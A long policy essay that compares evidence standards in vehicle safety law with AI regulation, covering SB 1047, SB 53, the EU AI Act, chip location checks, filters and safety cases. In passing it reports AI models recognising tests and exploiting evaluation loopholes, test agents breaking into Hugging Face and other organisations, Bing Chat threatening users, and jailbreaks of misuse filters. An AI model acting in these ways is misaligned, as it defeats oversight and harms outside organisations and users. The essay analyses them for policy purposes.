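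Insurers are useful because they already record crashes and pay for the damage. Their claims data on the centre brake light, for example, gave an estimate close to its long-term effect. Insurers also have a reason to support devices that protect strangers. A trucking company may not want to pay for better brakes to protect the people in the car ahead, but its insurer pays if the truck hits them. Claims are less useful for finding out why a device failed, which usually requires examining the vehicle.

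Probably none of these sources would have revealed in time that airbags endangered children. However, GAO's *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979), published less than six months after Wright's decision, said that tests had already indicated a possible danger to people out of position when the airbag inflated. It also said that the government had to evaluate actual experience with passive restraints.

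A regulator can also start with a mandate for only some vehicles. Adams's rule applied to the largest cars a year before medium-sized ones. If large cars had made up just a tenth of the 10 million new cars sold each year, and all of them had used airbags, a million would have been on the road by the end of the first year. At the average death rate, about 70 frontal deaths would have been expected during the year, enough to detect a 30% reduction. The death rate in large cars was lower, so detecting it might have taken a few months longer. By then manufacturers would already have paid to equip the medium-sized cars, but they could still have changed the design of the airbags.

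## The dispute over evidence in AI regulation

Regulators could count car crashes when they debated airbags. Some of the harms that people fear most from advanced AI, such as a biological attack by someone who could not have carried it out without AI, have not happened, so regulators have no cases to count. Since 2024, researchers and politicians have argued over whether this is a reason to delay regulation.

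The dispute grew over SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled.

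### Asking for strong evidence of risk

On 24 September 2024, while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill, 17 academics published the statement *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). The statement said that before policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard", and that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

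They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. A natural reading is that a rule needs better evidence if it is expensive or hard to undo. They wanted policymakers to act in the meantime, and called for more research on risks, more openness from developers and better monitoring of AI systems in use. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a particular dangerous capability, to possible responses. People who disagree about how likely a danger is could still agree on what to do if it appears, which is also the appeal of a conditional mandate.

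The statement called for researchers to measure marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. A chatbot that gives a fraudster advice a search engine would have found in a minute adds almost no marginal risk. Similarly, evaluators of car safety devices compare crashes in cars with and without a device.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, drew a stricter rule from this idea. In an essay that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) later criticized, he argued that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks". Under that rule, existing law always stays in place while the risks are not understood. The rule is also very hard to satisfy for rare disasters. Kahane and Dang could compare fatal crashes with and without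 antilock brakes, but nobody can compare the number of biological attacks with and without AI. Researchers can only measure steps towards an attack, for example whether beginners get further with a model than with a search engine.

Arvind Narayanan, who signed the 2024 statement, and Sayash Kapoor went further in their book *AI Snake Oil*. They argued that estimating the probability of disaster from AI that matches human abilities is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. They may be right about the estimates, but a regulator can respond to a danger without quantifying it, as Ely accepted in the truck brake case.

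Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with its author that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He probably meant a study of how quickly the systems are improving and what they may soon be able to do. He also pointed out that he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

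Most of his objections concerned the bill's design. Because it covered only the largest models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became just as dangerous. The bill also applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections would hold even if everyone agreed about the danger, so the veto is a less clear example of demanding proof of harm than Casper and colleagues suggest.

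Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress came closer to that demand when they wrote in an open letter to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic. In its view, they wanted lawmakers not to act on such risks until more was known.

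### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of what there is to know, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will overlook some risks entirely.

Developers decide what to disclose. Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web that Microsoft announced in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it, which other researchers could have learned from. Carmakers had similar power over the evidence on airbags.

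Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can quickly spot a model that makes hostile remarks about an ethnic group, but finding subtler prejudice in how a model describes people takes much more work. Casper and colleagues cite a study of standard tests for whether models are harmless, which found that many of the tests mostly measured how capable the models were.

A technology with a good record can still fail disastrously. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had a one-in-four chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still happen about 7.5% of the time (0.75⁹), so Challenger's own record could not rule out a risk that high. Other shuttles had also flown safely, which made the overall record somewhat more reassuring.

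Casper and colleagues also think that the people who produce the evidence tend to favour AI. Researchers who analysed 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that the papers emphasized performance far more often than ethics or the rights of users. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. This suggests that the evidence is biased in favour of AI, but not by how much. Some of it may be biased against AI, since researchers who look for dangerous behaviour design tests to provoke it, and their results can exaggerate how often it happens in ordinary use.

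Tobacco and oil companies called for more research long after they knew enough to act. Casper and colleagues quote them beside recent critics of AI regulation to show how similar they sound. The similarity is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show who is right. For example, a 1974 telegram to President Ford correctly called truck antilock brakes "not proven".

### Fifteen rules meant to produce evidence

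Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules would produce the missing understanding. They list 15 objectives for governments.

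| Type | Objectives |
| --- | --- |
| Institutions | 1. A government institute that studies AI risks and evaluates systems |
| Documents from developers | 2. Registration of the most advanced systems<br>3. Intended uses and basic facts such as scale<br>4. Internal risk assessments<br>5. Independent risk assessments<br>6. Plans to reduce risks<br>7. Reports on use and effects after release<br>8. Security measures<br>9. Computing power used<br>10. Shutdown procedures, if any exist |
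| Accountability | 11. Access to the documents, in full for regulators and redacted for the public<br>12. Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other measures | 13. Labels on AI-generated content<br>14. Protection for whistleblowers<br>15. Reports of serious incidents |

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States only one, a government institute.

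They think companies won't produce these documents voluntarily, because lawyers advise against writing down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. Their example is *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a California case about a fire in a Ford Pinto, in which the company's internal discussion of the risks helped the plaintiffs. If every developer has to keep records, and courts can compare them, a company that avoids writing anything down will look worse than its competitors.

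One counterargument Casper and colleagues consider is that the requirements would burden developers. They reply that substantive rules would burden them much more, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. This reply works well for those three companies but less well for smaller developers that have made no such promises.

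The other counterargument is that the information could lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. The reply is that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that a democracy should not be protected from information about what it consumes. Anyone who wants policy to follow evidence will find this hard to dispute, but bad evidence can also persuade people, so the argument depends heavily on how good the assessments are.

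Process rules also need less proof because a failed rule, like a failed airbag, usually leaves people about as safe as before. A useless risk report wastes time and money, but it does not make a model more dangerous. The main exception is a report that officials or customers wrongly trust.

### The charge of undisclosed interests

Casper and colleagues also accused some of the people behind the 2024 statement of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 (Fei-Fei Li, Joelle Pineau, Gaël Varoquaux, Ion Stoica and Percy Liang) had company roles that the statement did not list. Pineau was vice-president of AI research at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies that AI rules might affect, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. A note added to the statement in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and were giving their personal views, but it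 did not name the companies.

Casper (2025), in *Smokescreen*, repeated the broader charge that companies have captured AI research. The other side came closest to replying when it changed its disclosure practice. Many of the same academics published a follow-up article in *Science* in July 2025, which Stanford HAI introduced in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*. This time they listed outside roles, including Li's at World Labs and Stoica's at Databricks.

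Leaving those roles out of a political statement was a fault, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong. The 2024 statement also supported greater transparency about advanced models, which would have affected some of the companies involved.

### Where the two sides have moved closer

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that he would work with Li and other researchers to develop the "trajectory analysis" he had found missing (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025). Li was one of the report's three leaders, and Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 2024 statement, was one of its two lead writers.

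They still recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, but rejected the idea that only harm that has already happened counts as evidence. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also accepted historical comparisons, simulations and tests that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Because the existing evidence was limited, they recommended policies that would generate more of it, citing work by both their own side and Casper and colleagues.

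In 2024 Bommasani and his co-authors treated what developers should disclose as a question for further study, but nine months later he and new co-authors wrote that transparency begins with requiring industry to publish information. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a digital rights group, had welcomed the draft's "evidence-seeking policy" and cited Casper and colleagues in support.

The two sides still disagree about which developers the rules should cover. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on the cost of a model or the computing power used to train it, at least for process rules, because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues called computing power a poor guide to risk and thought regulators should use it only as a first filter, if at all.

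They also reported that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out the need for them. Anthropic's decision is an example of a low evidentiary bar, because the company acted without showing that the model was dangerous.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law covers several of the 15 objectives but does not settle the argument over substantive rules.

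*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor were all in the report's writing group, which suggests that they can agree on a description of the problem. However, the report makes no policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor.

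A government can partly avoid the dilemma by adopting rules that produce evidence, and both sides now support some of these rules. It still has to decide how much evidence to require before restricting what developers can build or release, and neither side has said how much would be enough.

### Proof of danger and proof of a remedy

Most of this debate is about evidence of hazards rather than evidence that safety measures work. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that policy should reflect scientific understanding of AI risks and of "how to successfully mitigate them", but in the next sentence they applied their high standard only to evidence of the risks. Casper and colleagues mostly discuss why evidence of danger may be missing. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security is one of the few prominent arguments about whether a measure would work.

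In the court cases over brakes and airbags, by contrast, hardly anyone disputed the danger, and the parties argued mostly about whether the devices would work. Even if everyone agreed that AI was dangerous, lawmakers would still face the same kind of argument over every safeguard they wanted to require.

In the California report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use seat belts, which they describe as a technology that "demonstrably works", to argue that regulation need not hold back an industry. Seat belts do work, but they are so simple that they are unusually easy to evaluate, and the example understates how hard it can be to show that a safeguard works. Many AI safeguards are more like the antilock brakes of 1975, which were complicated and hard to judge without long use.

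AI safeguards are also hard to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Volkswagen deliberately created a similar problem when it programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. A safeguard that seems to work in a laboratory may therefore do much worse in real use. A court that treated AI tests as Peck treated crash dummies might want a reliable test before upholding a safeguard that depends on one.

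Some of the discussion has begun to shift towards remedies. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report, which the California authors quote, warned that early measures might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 summary warns only that they might be ineffective. This change in wording is weak evidence on its own, but there are other signs. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), the report's November 2025 update focused on technical safeguards and risk management. The law firm Wiggin describes the dilemma as involving slow-emerging evidence about "mitigation strategies" as well as risks. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Bengio calls the gap between the pace of AI and "our ability to implement effective safeguards" a critical challenge.

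Better evidence of a hazard can still reduce how much evidence a regulator needs that a safeguard works. Suppose requiring a safeguard would save as many lives if it works as it would take if it is faulty. By the rule used earlier for brakes and airbags, the regulator should then require it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working. If the danger turns out to be twice as large, so that a working safeguard would save twice as many lives, a chance above one in three is enough. But even overwhelming proof of danger doesn't justify requiring a safeguard that doesn't work.

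### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and concluded that they had probably carried out the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

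After these incidents, nobody can reasonably call attacks by AI agents on outside systems hypothetical. The incidents are also evidence of marginal risk, since a search engine does not break into a company by itself. They provide much less evidence about how often such attacks are likely to happen, because estimating that requires knowing how many similar tests ended without trouble. They also provide little evidence about biological weapons or mass casualties, the harms Lofgren and her colleagues had doubted.

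How the incidents came to light supports Casper and colleagues' argument about disclosure. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Anthropic disclosed its cases at least three months after the earliest of its tests. A duty to report incidents might have led Anthropic to disclose sooner, though a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

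As evidence about remedies, the incidents mainly show that existing methods for keeping test agents away from outside systems had failed. NHTSA was in a similar position in late 1975, when it had reports of faulty antilock brakes but little evidence that its fixes worked. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Before requiring those safeguards of everyone by law, a regulator would need to know how often they fail and whether they would still work on a more capable model.

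## Which AI safety requirements a field-evidence rule would delay

A field-evidence rule for AI, which might be proposed as the strictest lesson of the truck brake case, would bar governments from requiring a safeguard until data from ordinary use showed that it was reliable and safe. Safeguards that other industries have used for decades would pass easily, but the rule would delay those that have barely been used outside the laboratory.

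The table applies the four questions from the vehicle cases to seven safeguards. Two of the laws in it are SB 53, California's 2025 law on large developers, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers AI systems and the general-purpose models they run on.

| Safeguard | Is the hazard real? | Does the safeguard work? | Could it do harm? | Can developers comply soon? | Law or bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
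| Incident reports and independent audits | Yes | Long record elsewhere, short one for AI | False reassurance, leaked weaknesses | Yes | SB 53 and AI Act for reports |
| Protection of model weights | Probably, with few public cases | Against most thieves, less surely against states | Slower research | Partly | SB 53, AI Act |
| Filters against biological and chemical misuse | Disputed | Good test results, but experts still get through | Blocked research | Yes, on developers' own servers | None by name |
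| Marking of AI-generated content | Yes | Until somebody removes the mark | Unmarked fakes look genuine | Mostly | AI Act, California law |
| Location checks on AI chips | Yes | In demonstrations, not yet against smugglers | False alarms, new security holes | Probably | Chip Security Act (bill) |
| Isolation of agents under test | Yes | Recent methods have failed | Less realistic tests | Yes | None by name |
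| Safety cases before large training runs | Disputed | Mixed record elsewhere | False confidence, delay | Unclear | None |

### Incident reports and audits

SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's first public summary of these reports isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the reporting requirement works.

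NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars since 2021. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later paid a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. The case suggests that a reporting requirement can expose what a company would rather hide, but it doesn't show that reporting prevents crashes.

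Bommasani and colleagues recommended incident reporting for AI partly because regulators could often use their existing powers to deal with the problems it uncovers. A reporting duty is therefore useful even where nobody has agreed on new rules.

Independent audits have less field evidence supporting them. SB 53 doesn't require them, though developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best recent example. It made public how many agents took part. But an investigation after an accident provides little evidence about whether an auditor would have spotted the danger beforehand.

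### Protecting weights and isolating agents

Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without its owner's safeguards. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the AI Act requires adequate security for the most capable general-purpose models.

Much of the evidence here is engineering analysis. One common protection limits how fast data can leave the building. Suppose the weights fill 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour:

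1,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte an hour = 1,000 hours, or about 42 days

A thief inside the network would have to go unnoticed for six weeks. If the thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the theft would take about ten days, and an employee who walked out with a disk would avoid the limit altogether. Developers can do this arithmetic without field data, but they need field data to learn how often staff switch the limit off because it slows their work, as some truck operators did with antilock brakes.

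The thefts that a protection prevents are hard to count, and a spy agency that steals model weights won't announce it. Field evidence for weight protection will therefore mostly show that it runs reliably, and will reveal little about whether it stops the most capable attackers.

The field evidence on isolation is mostly unfavorable because of the 2026 break-ins. Since Anthropic's happened in badly configured tests, stricter set-up and checking could probably prevent some failures without any new invention. Disconnecting the test computers from outside networks is the simplest remedy, but it makes some tests less realistic, so they might miss a dangerous ability.

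No law specifically requires isolation. SB 53 comes closest, since it requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A barrier that fails usually leaves outsiders no worse off than they would be without one, unless the developer runs riskier tests because it trusts the barrier. The case for requiring isolation on modest evidence is therefore fairly strong.

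### Filters against biological and chemical misuse

These filters are programs that read users' questions and a model's answers and block help with making weapons. Early in 2025 Anthropic tested its version against 10,000 artificial prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but running the model with them took about 24% more computing power.

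Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and within about a week four people got through all eight levels. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but that doing so was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

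These results are good evidence that filters make misuse harder. They don't show how many attacks filters prevent, which also depends on how much a model would help an attacker. In a randomized trial with models from mid-2025, beginners with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete a set of virus laboratory tasks than beginners with only the internet. The trial is a reason not to treat the hazard as proven, but it's weak grounds for dismissing the hazard because newer models may help more.

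The AI Act doesn't mention filters, but it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks. Under the EU's code of practice for those developers, these risks include chemical and biological weapons. A filter requirement would do little about models whose weights anyone can download, because a user can run them without the filter. The main harm from filters is to legitimate scientists, such as a vaccine researcher whose questions look like an attacker's. Developers can reduce this harm by exempting researchers they have vetted.

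### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that a computer can detect them. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for cost and the state of the art. A California law also requires marking, but only for images, video and sound. Bommasani and colleagues list it among the state measures due to take effect in 2026.

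Marking AI-generated content has been used in the field more than most AI safeguards. Google said in 2025 that its SynthID system, which hides a signal in the content, had marked more than 10 billion items. This shows that marking at scale is practical, but not that the marks survive deliberate attempts to remove them. Researchers at the University of Waterloo published a tool in 2025 that often removed hidden marks from images without any information about how the marks worked.

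Marks also depend on other companies to show them to viewers. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying a standard label to eight social media platforms, and only one told viewers that it wasn't real. As with the brake light, marking may work differently once it is widespread. If people come to expect a mark on every fake, they may trust an unmarked fake more.

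### Location checks on AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers obtain them through buyers in other countries. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to check whether chips have been diverted. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It was not yet law in early December, but Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it was on its way into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

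The best-known method uses the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server in a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The time taken limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,700 km away, because a signal would need at least 25 milliseconds to get there and back. A slow reply proves much less, since a busy network can also delay a nearby chip's reply. To make a distant chip look close, a smuggler would have to do something like steal the chip's secret key and install it in a computer near the server.

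The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the leading chip maker Nvidia, opposed the bill because it would mandate "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms (SIA (2026)). In a joint letter, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to evaluate the methods with NIST, the government's standards agency, before requiring any of them.

The claim that checks might be infeasible soon looked weaker. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had told him privately they could comply, though they put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would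 require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Nvidia largely controlled how much evidence existed, as car makers had with airbags.

Even field data from 100,000 processors is poor evidence of how well the system detects smuggling, because most of the processors' owners probably had no reason to cheat. The data would be better evidence of the false alarm rate, which could decide whether the system is workable. If a mandate covered a million chips, each checked once a day, and 0.01% of checks produced a false alarm, officials would have 100 false alarms to investigate every day.

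The *export controls* page from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, summarizes a cost-benefit analysis that found signal checks more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends combining the checks with a few inspections, which makes sense only if false alarms are rare. IAPS points out that signal checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler may divert the chips before anyone switches them on.

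A June version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), gave the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend methods, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. That schedule would be too short for a twelve-month field trial. The sponsors dealt with thin evidence by limiting the rule to techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so it would not force new technology. Commerce could also fall back on familiar methods, because inspections and company declarations would be among the options.

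Huizenga's text also limited the harm a faulty check could do. It did not direct Commerce to require changes to the hardware or a "kill switch" that could disable a chip. After two years, and annually for three more, Commerce would have to review how reliable the methods were, how easily people could defeat them, and whether they had created new vulnerabilities. This duty to monitor is more specific than the one Wright gave NHTSA for airbags. But the requirement would not end automatically if the checks failed. A waiver depended instead on national security and American competitiveness.

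The Office of Senator Cotton, which supported the checks, conceded in a letter that "no tool is foolproof". An imperfect check may still be worth requiring if exports stay about the same when it fails. Foster's next proposal is riskier. Infobae reports that he wants each advanced chip to verify a licence before it can connect. A fault in that system could shut down a lawful data centre, perhaps one that a hospital relies on, so mandating it should require much better evidence of reliability.

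### Safety cases before large training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Researchers have proposed that AI developers write one before training a very large model.

The record in other industries is mixed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the fire hazard. One reason was that field evidence, the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, had led them to assume it was safe and made them less careful.

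A safety case for training a model is harder to write than one for an aircraft, because the model doesn't exist yet. Developers can forecast its abilities from smaller models, but they can test the forecast only during or after training. In the safety case, they could commit to tests at set points and specify which results would stop the run, much like a conditional mandate. That would be better than relying on one large prediction, though it depends on the model not recognizing that it is being tested.

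No law requires a safety case before training. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have made developers adopt a written safety plan before training. Some risk exists before release, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. But there is almost no evidence on whether a safety case would have prevented the attack.

### The legal bar for states, federal agencies and the EU

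California can require most of these safeguards without compiling the kind of record NHTSA needs. When somebody challenges an ordinary economic law, courts ask only whether legislators could have had a rational reason for it. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that this reason may be "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data".

Laws that restrict speech need far more evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Justice Scalia wrote that the state's studies did not prove that the games caused harm, and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". A developer could argue that a filter requirement restricts what its model may tell people, or that a compulsory mark forces it to speak. Courts haven't settled how far a model's answers count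 as speech, and they accept factual labels more readily than bans. If the *Brown* test applied to filters, the disputed hazard evidence would seriously weaken the case for requiring them.

States also face challenges under federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue over state AI laws. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, but a court can strike down a state law that conflicts with a federal statute or places too heavy a burden on trade between states. These arguments depend much less on whether the safeguard works.

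No federal agency has general authority over the safety of AI models. If Congress gave one the same powers over AI that NHTSA has over cars, its rules would normally face full arbitrary-and-capricious review. The agency could probably justify a filter requirement with laboratory tests, as NHTSA justified airbags, if it answered scientists' objections and investigated credible reports of harm. Designing a repeatable test would be harder. Expert attackers improvise, so two teams might reach different verdicts on the same filter, and Peck rejected a crash dummy for much the same fault.

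The chip bill, which covers the least-tested hardware safeguard in the table, is an exception. Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*, exempts export control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. Huizenga's June text applied that exemption to the new chip requirements. If the final law keeps it, a company probably couldn't use the ordinary test to argue that Commerce had too little evidence, although it might still claim that the rule violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. The chip rule would then face weaker court review than any other federal rule discussed here.

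EU courts let legislators act under greater uncertainty. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a European court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists disagreed about the danger to people. It held that EU institutions could act before a risk was fully apparent, but not if the risk was purely hypothetical. The ruling probably applies to AI too, but this is untested because the case concerned public health.

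The AI Act includes some of its evidence requirements in the duties it imposes. A provider whose marks on AI-generated content fail against a sophisticated attack can argue that nothing better was technically feasible. This lets the duty begin before the technology is finished and become stricter as the technology improves. It could also lead to years of argument about what "feasible" means.

The EU chose to delay its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Many countries had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission did not claim that the duties were useless or dangerous, so its reasoning is closer to Peck's on crash dummies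 than to Ely's on truck brakes.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start some months after it confirmed that standards were ready, with final dates in case they never were. The final law dropped that condition and set later dates. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 account, most high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original duties would have started, so companies that had prepared on time had already paid to do so.

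### Twelve months of data on a model that has been replaced

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 and had replaced it three times by 5 February 2026, with versions 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6, or roughly once every three months. If a regulator had started collecting a year of field data on Opus 4's safeguards on its release date, then moved fairly quickly, any requirement based on that data would still have come after all three replacements.

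| Step | Months | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field data | 12 | May 2026 |
| Analysis and draft rule | 3 | August 2026 |
| Public comment and final rule | 6 | February 2027 |
| Lead time | 6 | August 2027 |

The rule would take effect after 27 months. At the same pace of releases, the model would by then be about nine versions behind. If every new version needed its own year of data, none would qualify before its successor came out.

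Field evidence for a safeguard is more likely to still apply to a new model if the safeguard is separate from the model. A filter that checks text can stay much the same while the model behind it changes, so part of its record carries over. Records for incident reporting and weight protection also carry over. Past records are least useful for isolation, because a more capable agent may find an escape route that the old one missed.

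Wide use also produces some data very quickly. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its filter wrongly blocks one in 10,000, it will produce 10,000 wrong refusals on the first day. A fleet of trucks would need years to produce that many faults. Developers could therefore meet a field-evidence requirement within days for frequent and visible failures, which is a good argument against the claim that AI moves too fast for such rules.

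But users often complain when the filter blocks a harmless question, while those who get past it keep quiet, so data on misses come mostly from experts who attack the system on purpose.

Rare disasters are out of reach altogether. Suppose that without a safeguard there would be one AI-assisted biological attack every ten years on average, and that the safeguard halves the risk. A year with no attack has a 90% chance without the safeguard and a 95% chance with it, so a quiet year tells the regulator almost nothing. The formula used earlier for airbags gives the number of expected attacks needed to recognize the benefit:

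0.5 × E = 1.645 × √E + 0.84 × √(0.5 × E)

Meeting a field-evidence rule would take about 20 expected attacks, or about 200 years at one expected attack per decade. Billions of conversations with AI wouldn't shorten this, because the number of attacks depends on how many people want to carry one out.

### What the rule would stop, slow or leave alone

The effect of a field-evidence rule depends on what the data must show. Ely asked for evidence that antilock brakes were reliable and safe in use, which a fleet study could provide. A stricter rule might require evidence that the safeguard had reduced the harm it was meant to prevent.

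| Safeguard | If data must show reliable and safe use | If data must show less harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Leave alone | Stop |
| Independent audits | Slow slightly | Stop |
| Protection of model weights | Leave basic measures alone, slow the strictest | Stop |
| Filters | Slow by months | Stop |
| Marking | Slow slightly | Slow by years |
| Location checks on chips | Slow by a year or more | Slow by years |
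| Isolation of test agents | Slow by months | Slow by a year or more |
| Safety cases before training | Stop, unless developers volunteer | Stop |

Marking and location checks would meet the stricter version of the rule more easily than filters because fraud and smuggling are common enough to count, at least roughly. Isolation would also meet it more easily because developers run so many tests that they could compare escape rates under different arrangements. The disasters that filters are meant to prevent are too rare to measure in either of these ways.

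Even the milder version of the rule would work badly for incident reports if a government didn't accept evidence from other industries. The regulator would refuse to collect reports because it had too few of them, a circular problem that Casper and colleagues warned about.

A short wait could be worthwhile for filters and location checks if somebody used it to measure false alarms and publish the results. The milder rule would do the most damage to safety cases for training runs, because nobody can collect field evidence about them until developers have written some. A government that wanted the evidence could pay for trials or require safety cases for a few of the largest runs, without yet letting officials use them to block training.
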